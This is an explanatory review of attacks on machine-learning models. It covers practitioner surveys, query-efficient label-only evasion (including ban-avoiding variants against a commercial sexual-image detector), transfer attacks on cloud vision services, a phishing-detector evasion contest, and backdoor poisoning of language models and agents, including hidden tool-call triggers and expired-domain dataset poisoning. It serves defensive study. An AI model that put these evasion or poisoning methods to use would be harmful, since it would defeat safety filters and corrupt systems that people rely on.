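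A phone app that recognises pictures without an internet connection has to store its model on the phone. If the developer leaves the file unprotected, anyone who unpacks the app can copy it. Encryption makes this harder, but the phone must decrypt the parameters to use them, and a determined owner may then be able to read them from memory. Whoever extracts the model has white-box access and can query it without the company noticing, unrestricted by any query limit on the company's servers.

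Grosse and colleagues asked the 271 practitioners where they trained their models but not where the finished models ran. Some companies that ship a model inside a product may have described its parameters as closed because they never published them. If so, the 7.7% with public parameters understates the share of models whose parameters outsiders can get. An attacker who owns a phone can study the model on it, but to attack another customer, they also need a way to change the input to that customer's phone.

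### What practitioners know about their own exposure

The other studies of practitioners mostly cover how worried and how prepared they are. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations, 10 of them in cybersecurity. Ten organisations said poisoning was the attack that would affect them most, and only two chose evasion by altered digital inputs. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer about their defences, 22 said they lacked the right tools. One security analyst thought attacks on models looked "futuristic" and worried more about fraudulent e-mails and ordinary malware.

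In the survey of 139 respondents, 17.3% said that someone or something had already circumvented their machine learning systems. When Grosse and colleagues read the descriptions, they classified only five, or 3.6% of the sample, as attacks on a model. Three were evasion attacks, though the respondents doubted that two of these were deliberate. The other two were poisoning attacks. In one, workers who labelled the training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work. A question about third-party access could easily miss these workers, because they had permission to change the labels.

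Another respondent described users who tried different comments to learn which ones a spam filter would block, then shared what they learned. These users had query access through an ordinary comment box. A developer who thinks of queries as API calls might not count this as query access.

People who dismissed an attack often cited lack of access. Fourteen replies dismissed poisoning because outsiders could not access the training data, and 11 dismissed evasion because attackers could not access the inputs. Others doubted that anyone would have a motive. These judgements may be correct, but the interviews in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) give reason for caution.

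Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through a freelancing website. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning. One participant worked for a company that let clients use its models through a programming interface. An attacker could have submitted altered inputs through that interface, but the participant believed that evasion would require breaking into the company's internal systems.

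This kind of mistake affects the survey of 271 respondents less, because Grosse and colleagues asked about access rather than whether an attack was possible. The engineer could have misunderstood evasion and still known how many queries the interface allowed. Answers about data are more prone to error. Several of Mink and colleagues' interviewees didn't know how other teams had gathered or processed the data they used, and some assumed it was safe because it came from inside the company or from a client. Grosse and colleagues told respondents that educated guesses were enough for the questions on public data and query numbers.

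Self-reports are therefore reasonable evidence about access that a company grants on purpose, such as a public interface or a published model. They are weaker evidence about accidental access, and Grosse and colleagues accept that the real exposure may be higher. They are weaker still as evidence of how many attacks occur. None of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks, so they could have missed a successful one. Grosse and colleagues asked their 271 respondents how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were too uninformative to use.

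### Has access widened since 2023?

The newer studies don't repeat the questions about access. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023, but did not measure how open the participants' models were. Concern about attacks was associated with education or work experience in security, but not with a background in machine learning. Twelve people are too few to establish this pattern.

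Meetings of practitioners give some idea of how companies handle outside models, mainly large language models. At an industry meeting in September 2024, one participant said it was an open problem to verify that a downloaded model came from its claimed author and that nobody had tampered with it (*S3C2 Summit 2024-09*, 2025). Government participants at a July 2025 meeting warned that public models can be vulnerable even after millions of downloads, and said that the training data for the models they used was not public (*S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, 2026). In September 2025, industry participants said that they found it hard to choose third-party models they could trust, and that teams often relied on company agreements and internal checks (*S3C2 Summit 2025-09*, 2026).

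These accounts show that the problem of trusting outside models persisted, but they contain no figures on how many companies use them. If more companies now build on published models, more attackers can obtain a model closely related to their target, and a single corrupted model can reach more victims. The direction of the change is fairly clear, but its size is unknown, so the 48.1% from 2023 is still the best available starting point.

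In 2020, ten of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed already rented a model from a provider, and some expected the provider to take care of security. The parameters stay on the provider's servers, so neither the company nor the attacker can see them. But if the provider sells the same model to the public, an attacker can open an account and experiment there. The company may allow outsiders only ten queries to its own product and never see the thousands that the attacker sends to the provider.

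## How much can an attacker do without seeing inside the model?

An attacker who can't read a model's parameters has two ways to find an altered input that the model gets wrong. They can query the model repeatedly and work out from its answers which changes help, or they can use a surrogate model to prepare a transfer attack.

### Searching with scores or labels

Querying is easiest when the model returns a score. In the linear example from the first section, an attacker who changes one feature at a time can learn all 1,000 weights in 1,001 queries, but pushing the score from 0.8 to below zero takes only 802. Each feature moved by 0.1 in the right direction lowers the score by 0.001, so the attacker needs the signs of only 801 weights.

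Many services return only a label, such as "accepted" or "rejected". A small change to one feature usually leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker learns little from it. The label typically changes only near the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to another (*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, 2025). Attackers who see only labels therefore have to search near this boundary.

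To find the boundary, the attacker takes the accepted input and any input that the model rejects, and queries the point halfway between them. The label shows which half contains the boundary, and the attacker repeats the step on that half. If the rejected input scores −0.8, the two scores are 1.6 apart, and 11 queries narrow the gap to less than 0.001. At the accepted end of the gap, raising a feature by 0.1 flips the label if the feature's weight is negative and leaves it unchanged if the weight is positive. One query per feature therefore reveals the sign of every weight. Hiding the scores raises the attack's total only from 802 queries to 812.

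Real models are harder to attack. In the example, all the weights are the same size and the boundary is flat, so whatever the attacker learns at one point holds everywhere. A neural network's boundary curves, so the attacker has to measure it again after each move. A photograph can also have more than 100,000 entries, so using one query per entry can take more than 100,000 queries.

Most published attacks that use only labels follow the same plan, as Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) explain in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. The attacker picks a direction in which to change the input, measures the distance to the model's decision boundary in that direction, and adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. In HopSkipJump, the attacker tries many small random changes at the boundary and uses the resulting labels to estimate the best direction. In RayS, every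 pixel moves by the same amount, either up or down. The attacker reverses the direction for a rectangle of pixels at once and keeps the reversal if it shortens the distance to the boundary. This saves queries because neighbouring pixels often need to move the same way.

The attacker may not need most of the signs either. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which the signs of the top 20% to 30% of gradient entries were enough to fool image classifiers more than 70% of the time. A minority of the pixels seems to have most of the influence in these networks, whereas every feature matters equally in the linear example.

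### How far the query counts have fallen

The original label-only attack, the Boundary Attack of 2017, took more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later attacks cut this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Debenedetti and colleagues compared several of them on a standard ImageNet classifier and counted the queries each needed to bring the median change within a set limit. They also counted "flagged" queries, which the model puts in the class the attacker is trying to escape.

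| Attack | Limit on the change | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Euclidean length 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | Euclidean length 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | Euclidean length 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | Euclidean length 10 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | 8/255 per pixel | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | 8/255 per pixel | 328 | 244 |

The Boundary Attack needs far fewer queries here than its original 100,000, probably because the limit is looser. In the linear example, if each feature could move by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the attacker would need 401 signs rather than 801. A query count therefore means little without the size of the allowed change. The limits apply to the median, so about half the images still needed a larger change when the attacker reached these query counts.

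More recent work focuses on the first few queries. Liu and colleagues point out that most attacks start in a random direction or by moving every pixel the same way, and that a poor start is hard to correct with fewer than 100 queries. They choose the starting direction from the pattern of coarse and fine detail in the picture, which uses no queries. They report more successes than earlier label-only attacks, especially when few queries are allowed, and their targets include commercial services. If these gains hold up, companies that allow only a few dozen queries are less safe than the older query counts suggest.

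Attackers can also combine queries with a surrogate model. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* describes a version of its attack that uses a surrogate to help estimate the best direction and corrects the estimate with the target's labels. According to Liu and colleagues, the surrogate helps less when it has a different architecture from the target or was trained on a different kind of data.

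### What a flagged query costs

Counting every query equally makes sense if the attacker pays a fixed fee for each. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that it is misleading for systems that look for forbidden material. Someone trying to post a banned picture can upload holiday photographs all day, but each blocked upload puts the account at risk. They therefore propose this measure of cost:

cost = (total queries × cost of any query) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flagged one).

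At least half the queries in the table are flagged. This is hard to avoid when the attacker tries random changes at the boundary, because about half of them land on each side. But the attacker can trigger fewer flags when measuring the distance to the boundary. Suppose there are 1,000 possible positions between an input that passes and one that the model flags. Repeatedly halving the gap takes about 10 queries, of which about five are flagged. Starting at the passing end and moving one position at a time takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. Moving in steps of about 32 until a query is flagged, then in single steps from the last position that passed, takes at most about 63 queries, with two flagged.

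Debenedetti and colleagues tried both approaches on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. Ordinary RayS took 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median change of 32/255 per pixel, which is visible but leaves the subject recognisable. Their stealthier version took 311 queries to reach the same median, but only 79 were flagged. The detector was much harder to evade than their laboratory models, presumably because it accepts only whole-number pixel values, which hides the effect of very small changes.

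Ordinary RayS needs fewer total queries than the stealthy version, but more of its queries are flagged (172 compared with 79). If each flagged query independently carries a 1% chance of a permanent ban, an attacker with a single account has an 18% chance (0.99¹⁷²) of finishing ordinary RayS and a 45% chance (0.99⁷⁹) of finishing the stealthy version. If the chance of a ban is 5%, these fall to about 0.015% and 1.7%. HopSkipJump, with the 1,789 flagged queries in the table, has about a one in 64 million chance of finishing even at a 1% risk.

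An attacker who can open a new account and continue is in a much better position. At a 1% risk, they should expect 1.7 bans with ordinary RayS and 0.8 with the stealthy version. The stealthy version needs 86 more queries but avoids 0.93 bans, so it is the better choice if replacing an account is more of a burden than making about 92 queries. Bans can therefore stop someone whose account is hard to replace, such as a bank customer, but they only raise costs for someone who buys accounts in bulk.

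Debenedetti and colleagues made a similar estimate using Meta's published rules, which block an account from posting for a day after seven violations. The stealthy attacker would need about 12 accounts and the ordinary one about 25. These numbers are hypothetical, because the detector they attacked didn't punish anyone for flagged queries.

A platform can also make its answers less useful to an attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook checks a post for signs of automation, a fake account and unusual activity before any model judges its content. The automation check is meant to stop the rapid, repeated queries these attacks rely on. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which check blocked them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. If each answer in the 11-step search above had an independent 10% chance of being wrong for such reasons, all 11 would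 be right only 31% of the time.

Another defence, Blacklight, is designed to detect the series of queries an attack produces. Liu and colleagues report that it detected none of their attacks, so a company shouldn't rely on it alone.

### Building or copying a surrogate

A transfer attack avoids these problems because the attacker searches for adversarial inputs on their own surrogate model instead of querying the target. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, gives this as a reason transfer attacks are popular, since there are no queries to arouse suspicion. The attacker can also use any white-box method, because they know everything about the surrogate. However, it is difficult to get a surrogate that makes the same mistakes as the target.

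An attacker who can't see inside the target model can use a substitute. They can train one on similar data, download a public one, or copy the target. To copy it, they send it inputs, record its answers and train a new model to reproduce them. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers that do this to image classifiers. Some attackers had pictures like those the target was trained on, while others had pictures of the same subject from another source, unrelated pictures, or no real pictures. Some saw the target's probabilities and others only its labels, and many used a different architecture from the target's.

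So an attacker doesn't strictly need any of this knowledge, but it is hard to say how much each piece helps. Oliynyk and colleagues found that few of the papers stated their threat model explicitly and that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared with one another. Copying a model can also take many queries. In the count by Grosse and colleagues described in the previous section, the attacks in 26 of 40 model-stealing papers needed more than 1,000.

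Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish three ways to judge a copy. Accuracy is how often it gives the right answer, fidelity is how often it agrees with the target, and transferability is how often an input that fools the copy also fools the target. A saboteur needs transferability, which a copy can lack even when its accuracy and fidelity are high. If ordinary inputs to the linear model differ in only ten features, a copy with the right weights for those ten and random signs for the other 990 can match the target on every ordinary input. But about 505 of the copy's 1,000 signs are right, so an attack built on it lowers the target's score by only about 0.01.

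Whether a copy of the model is worth making depends on how many inputs the attacker wants to alter. A copy that takes 10,000 queries uses as many as about 30 RayS attacks at 328 queries each, so it makes little sense for a single picture but may be worthwhile for thousands. Copying also doesn't eliminate the risk of a ban. As Debenedetti and colleagues point out, someone copying a detector of forbidden material has to send it examples of that material, and some will be flagged.

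### Transfer against commercial image services

Laboratory tests of transfer often use a surrogate and a target trained on the same data. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, instead tested transfer on four commercial services whose data and architecture they didn't know. They trained surrogates on small sets of pictures in ten categories, altered the same 200 pictures with each of 180 combinations of surrogate and attack, and sent the altered pictures to the services.

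The second column below shows how often a service failed to give the right label, averaged over the combinations. The third shows how often it gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. The last column is for pictures with random noise, explained below.

| Service | Right label missing | Surrogate's wrong label given | Right label missing, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
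| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The services return several labels with confidence scores, so one reply can contain both the right label and the surrogate's wrong one. That is how Aliyun's third column can exceed its second. Mao and colleagues ignored labels below a confidence threshold of 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for the other two, and they warn against using the results to rank the services. The rates also include any pictures that a service would have mislabelled without an attack.

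These are averages over randomly chosen combinations, so an attacker who chooses well can do better. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, raised the failure rate by about seven percentage points more than a version with many small steps. Mao and colleagues suggest that the more elaborate attacks exploit details of the surrogate that the target doesn't share.

Mao and colleagues conclude that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error. Surrogates pretrained on a large dataset were about 5% more accurate, yet attacks built on them were slightly less likely to make a service miss the right label, though more likely to make it give the same wrong label as the surrogate. In one family of networks, the 16-layer version did 7.8 points better than the 11-layer version, while the 13-layer and 19-layer versions did no better than the 11-layer one. An attacker can learn from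 trial and error only by querying the target or something close to it, so an attacker who makes no queries is likely to do worse than the best published results.

The most surprising result came from random noise. Mao and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value in a picture by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. They drew new noise until the surrogate made a mistake, or gave up after 1,000 tries. This method used no gradients, yet it made the services fail more often than the 180 combinations did on average. The noise is more than three times the 8/255 limit in the earlier table, and it changes every pixel by the full amount. I suspect these tests partly measure how well a service copes with degraded pictures, rather than how much it has in common with the surrogate.

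The rates are for the services as they were in 2022, and their models may have changed since. In a 2026 comparison, Fenaux and colleagues also found that the choice of surrogate matters, but they didn't include commercial services.

### Inputs that still have to work

An attacker can change any pixel in an image and still have an image. But modified malware must still run, a phishing page must still look convincing, and a fraudulent payment must still reach the thief, so attackers in these fields start with a list of changes that keep the attack working and search only among those. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) gives hiding malicious code in a harmless PDF and adding innocent words to spam as long-standing examples. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes the general aim as changing a malicious file until it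 resembles a harmless one.

After each change, the attacker must check that the input still works. They can often do this without the target's help, for example by running modified malware on their own computer. A thief may be unable to test a fraudulent payment this way, because only a real payment shows whether the money arrives.

The restriction can make small changes useless. Suppose that half the weights in the linear example are negative and that the attacker can only add material to a file, which raises features but never lowers them. The attacker can then lower the score only by raising the 500 features with negative weights. Raising each by 0.1 lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.3, and the attack fails. But people don't usually look at the inside of a program file the way they look at a photograph, so the attacker may be free to add more. Raising the same features by 0.2 lowers the score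 from 0.8 to −0.2, and the attack succeeds. Apruzzese and colleagues likewise argue that changes to malware can be large as long as they are physically possible.

In fraud, the attacker often can't settle for a smaller sum. A thief may find that a model stops a payment of €5,000 but allows one of €200. Moving the full amount then takes 25 payments, each of which gives the bank another chance to notice. If each payment has a 1% chance of freezing the account, the thief has a 78% chance of getting them all through.

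A 2020 malware contest, which Apruzzese and colleagues also describe, shows that an attacker may need little sophistication. Defenders first submitted detectors that had to catch at least 90% of malware and wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless files. Attackers then received 50 malicious programs and could alter them in any way that kept them working. They couldn't see inside the detectors, but they could submit files and read the estimated probability that each was malicious. The best defence combined several methods, including a layer designed to catch people probing it, and stopped 77% of the altered files. The winning attackers still got all 50 programs past every detector by embedding each one in another program.

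### The phishing contest of 2021

Apruzzese and colleagues studied a later contest in more detail to find out what it takes to attack with few queries. Contestants received the HTML code of ten phishing pages and had to alter it so that each page looked the same in a browser but evaded seven detectors. They knew nothing about the detectors except that they analysed HTML. They could submit any page and see the probability of phishing that each detector assigned to it, and anything below 0.1 counted as an evasion. The contest lasted 42 days from 6 August 2021, with unlimited submissions and a public leaderboard. The organisers ranked contestants by evasions and by number of queries.

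Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. With 70 page-detector pairs, this would have taken 70 queries even if every first try had succeeded.

| Team | Queries | Queries per pair | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners, two Kaspersky scientists | 320 | 4.6 | day 31 | day 42 |
| Runners-up | 343 | 4.9 | day 31 | day 41 |
| Solo contestant, third place | 608 | 8.7 | day 5 | day 12 |
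| Fourth place | 9,982 | 143 | day 17 | by day 42 |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries, 47% fewer than the solo contestant's, but it was not necessarily the easiest. The winners were two people who finished on day 42, so they worked at most 84 person-days, while the solo contestant finished on day 12 and worked at most 12. This comparison is rough because nobody recorded how many hours anyone worked.

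From day 12, everyone could see that 608 queries were enough for a perfect score, so the later teams knew they had to use fewer. The winners said they first considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw that the leaders had used only 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt part of this account because the score of 343 appeared on day 41, only seven hours before the winners submitted nine pages that evaded every detector. The researchers also think that neither of the top two teams would have used so few queries without the solo contestant's example.

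The top three relied on their knowledge of web pages. The winners made sophisticated changes to the HTML that drew on long experience. The fourth team probably automated its search with little human effort. It used 16 times as many queries as the solo contestant and reached the same result. Expertise and queries can therefore largely replace each other, and a query limit hinders the automated attacker most. Apruzzese and colleagues have published the contest data, so others can check this interpretation.

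The contestants saw exact probabilities, and nobody banned them for submitting phishing pages. A criminal might lack both advantages. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a commercial phishing detector that is harder to query. To see its verdicts, an attacker must subscribe to the product, open their own phishing page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist, so even 320 queries would be slow.

### Which knowledge an attacker can do without

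The contest and the label-only attacks show that an attacker can succeed without the model's parameters, architecture or training data. Exact scores help but aren't essential. Mao and colleagues' results with random noise suggest that an attacker who can accept a visible change sometimes doesn't even need gradients from a surrogate.

An attacker still needs to know what the model is for, what kind of input it takes and which changes leave that input useful. A criminal who writes malware for a living, for example, already has this expertise. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a threat model should assume it by default, because it is knowledge of the field and not of the particular system.

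The attacker also needs some evidence about which changes will help, whether from the target's answers, a surrogate or experience. Experience alone is sometimes enough. Apruzzese and colleagues mention researchers who attacked a real speech-recognition system without seeing inside it or querying it, guessing that their altered recordings would transfer better with characteristics of natural spoken commands.

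Without answers from the target, though, the attacker can't tell whether a guess is good until they use it. How much this matters depends on the consequences of failure. At the average success rate of 6.4% against Aliyun, an attacker who sends 1,000 altered pictures can expect about 64 to succeed, but one who needs a particular picture to work the first time will probably fail.

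## How much training data must a saboteur control?

Someone who poisons a model acts before anyone uses it, so they don't need queries or a surrogate model, but they do need to get altered examples into the training data. Most of the poisoning and backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with real-world practice let the attacker alter 10% to 30% of that data, which few outsiders could do. Recent experiments suggest that a backdoor can require far less, and that the attacker's share of the data may be the wrong measure.

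### Why a backdoor takes less data

Suppose a simple spam filter records, for each word, what fraction of the training messages containing it were spam. The word "invoice" appears in 10,000 legitimate messages and no spam. An attacker who wants the filter to block invoices must push the fraction above one half, which takes more than 10,000 spam messages containing the word. If the filter is trained on ten times as much legitimate mail, the attacker needs more than 100,000.

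Another attacker wants spam to get through whenever it contains the made-up word "zorvex". No clean message contains that word, so if the attacker adds ten messages that do and labels them as legitimate, that is enough to make the fraction of "zorvex" messages labelled as spam zero. Ten are still enough if the company collects ten times as much mail. The made-up word is called a trigger, and the weakness the attacker has planted is called a backdoor.

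An attacker who wants a model to give wrong answers on ordinary inputs must outweigh the clean examples that give a different answer for the same inputs. To lower the model's accuracy in general, the attacker must do this for many kinds of input at once. An attacker who wants wrong answers only when the input contains a chosen trigger has no clean examples to outweigh, because the trigger doesn't appear in clean data.

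Neural networks don't count words, but something similar happens when they learn. The training program takes a batch of b examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the step size is r, an example with gradient g moves the parameters by r × g / b. When the developer goes through the data once, N poisoned examples therefore move the parameters by roughly

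N × r × g / b.

The number of clean examples doesn't appear in this formula and matters only to the extent that those examples push the same parameters back. The formula is a simplification, since g changes during training and the trigger shares parameters with everything else the network has learned. But it shows why the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their share of the training data.

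*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares backdoors with label flipping on ordinary classifiers of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. The backdoored classifiers put between 96.67% and 100% of the pictures with the trigger into the attacker's class. On the clothing pictures, the backdoor lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 3.3 percentage points, for a linear classifier with 20% of its training data poisoned. Label flipping visibly lowered accuracy on clean images. A developer who checks a new model on clean test data therefore has a good chance of noticing flipped labels but little chance of noticing a backdoor.

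### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the training data. They used large language models, which are first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining.

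Developers usually train larger models on more text. Souly and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. Larger models would therefore be harder to poison if an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the text, such as the 0.1% that an earlier study assumed.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, making eight combinations of model size and data. They trained each combination separately with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

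Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is roughly the number of next tokens that seem equally likely at each point, so it is low for ordinary prose and high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by 50.

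The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The minimum number needed for this attack therefore lies somewhere between the two. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, after they had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the older assumption of 0.1%.

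| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

For the largest model, the older assumption overstates how much data an attacker must control by a factor of about 600. If the number of documents needed stays constant at 250, poisoning also gets easier as models grow, because larger training sets offer more places to insert them.

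In the main comparison, larger models also train on more clean text. The extra text might dilute the poison, but a larger model also learns more from each example, which might offset the dilution. The runs with half and double the text help separate these effects by varying the amount of clean data fourfold for the same model. This made little difference, so dilution seems to be weak even without a larger model to offset it.

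### The same test during fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found a similar result when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead. They used OpenAI's public interface to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a question contained a trigger. The training sets had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time. A formula they fitted to the results implies that an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples when the dataset grows a hundredfold. They warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so this estimate is rough.

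In another test, researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again affected the attack's success much more than the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still behaved normally without the trigger.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on the learning rate. With a training set of 1,000 examples, the German backdoor took about 90 poisoned examples at the lowest learning rate and 20 at a rate 16 times as high. The simple formula above correctly predicts a reduction, but it predicts a 16-fold one, and the actual reduction was about 4.5-fold. An outsider doesn't choose the learning rate and usually doesn't know it, so a careful attacker would plant more examples than the minimum.

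The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on how they are spread across training batches. Souly and colleagues took partly trained versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and gave them batches that consisted entirely of poisoned text. The German backdoor worked well after four batches, regardless of how much clean text the model had already seen. But each batch held 1,024 examples, so the attack used about 4,100 poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, so packing many examples into one step makes each less effective. An attacker on the open web would normally avoid this problem, because developers shuffle their data, which spreads the poisoned examples across batches.

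### What the experiment leaves open

Gibberish is easy to teach a model but not very useful to a saboteur. It could embarrass a company or disable a service for anyone who enters the trigger, but it doesn't make the model give a particular wrong answer. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour may take more data. Their German backdoor is more specific, but they tested it during fine-tuning and by resuming the training of a half-trained model, not in the 72 models they trained from scratch.

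The backdoor also has to last until the model is in use. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they couldn't explain the pattern from the three mixtures they compared. In the Llama model, poison that came only at the start of fine-tuning had almost no effect after 100,000 clean examples.

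Before releasing a language model, developers normally train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues imitated this stage by teaching their German-switching models to answer in English even when the question was in German. The attack's success rate fell almost to zero for Pythia and, after 100 such examples, below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The result is encouraging, but the test was perhaps too easy, because the new training taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose the examples so well. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier work in which backdoors survived this kind of training, especially in larger models, although the researchers had planted them by fine-tuning rather than during pretraining.

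Finally, the experiment assumes that the attacker can put 250 documents of their choice into the training data. Souly and colleagues don't claim to have shown a complete attack, from publishing a document to misbehaviour in a released product.

### Later tests with other behaviours

*SilentCall* (2026) also compares the number of poisoned examples with their share of the training data, here for an agent, a language model that can operate other software by issuing commands called tool calls. The backdoor made the agent issue a hidden tool call. The 161 fine-tuning runs used a model with 4 billion parameters, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as a success if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time.

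No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Near the boundary, success depended on the random seed. It showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data, which is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. But this attack needed more than ten times as many poisoned examples as the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The amount of clean data also varied only fourfold, so this is a much weaker test of dilution than the earlier fine-tuning experiments, where it varied a hundredfold.

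*SilentCall* also found that without enough clean data, the agent issued the hidden call even when the trigger was absent, which a developer would soon notice. According to the paper, the attacker therefore needs enough poison to install the backdoor but no more than the amount of clean data. That upper limit constrains someone who poisons a small fine-tuning set, but an outsider who poisons a huge public dataset will never reach it.

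An attacker might want a more selective trigger because nobody would set it off by accident, but such triggers also take more examples to learn. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the backdoor activates only if a text contains all of k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10. The experiments used between 30 and 10,000 examples. With nine strings, the model failed to learn the rule in some runs even from 10,000 examples. With ten, it failed in most runs.

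The same experiments measured how many labelled examples a defender needs to learn the trigger rule. The sample sizes were spaced roughly a factor of three apart, and the defender needed either the same size as the attacker or the next one up. An attacker therefore can't easily choose a trigger that takes few examples to plant but very many to learn. But the defender's examples must show which inputs set off the backdoor, and a defender who has never seen the backdoor at work must first find such examples.

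Many other studies report only the share of data poisoned. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), a backdoor in a model that writes code for designing computer chips worked 45.5% of the time with 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned and 97% of the time with 10%. This is consistent with the constant-number result. If the dataset stays the same size, ten times the share is also ten times the number of poisoned examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of share from the effect of number.

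### Buying expired domains

Getting even a few hundred examples into the right dataset may be the hard part for an outsider. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this without guessing which parts of the web a developer will collect.

The first attack exploits the way large image datasets are distributed. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with a caption for each picture. Anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years after the list was made. By then, some owners will have let their domain names expire. An attacker can buy an expired domain and put a different picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterward will receive the new picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this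 split-view poisoning because the people who made the list and the people who use it see different pictures.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" used the prices of expired domains to calculate how much of each dataset an attacker could control by buying them. For LAION-400M and the similar COYO-700M, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the pictures. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 pictures at roughly 0.15 cents each. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05%. A dataset can be vulnerable as soon as it is released. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and on the day of its release, an attacker could already have controlled 0.1% of it by buying domains for less than $1,000 in total.

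Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. They returned an error message instead of a picture, so they didn't poison any data. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The attacker can't change the captions, so Carlini and colleagues chose pictures whose captions already contained the word they wanted. To make a model call one unrelated picture an apple, they took 1,000 addresses with "apple" in the caption and put that picture at all of them in their own copy of the dataset. They did this for ten pictures and ten words, using only domains that cost at most $1,000 in total, and then trained a model on the altered copy. The model gave the attacker's answer for six of the ten pictures. In a second test, they used captions marked as unsafe to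 try to make a filter for sexual images reject ten harmless pictures, and it rejected nine.

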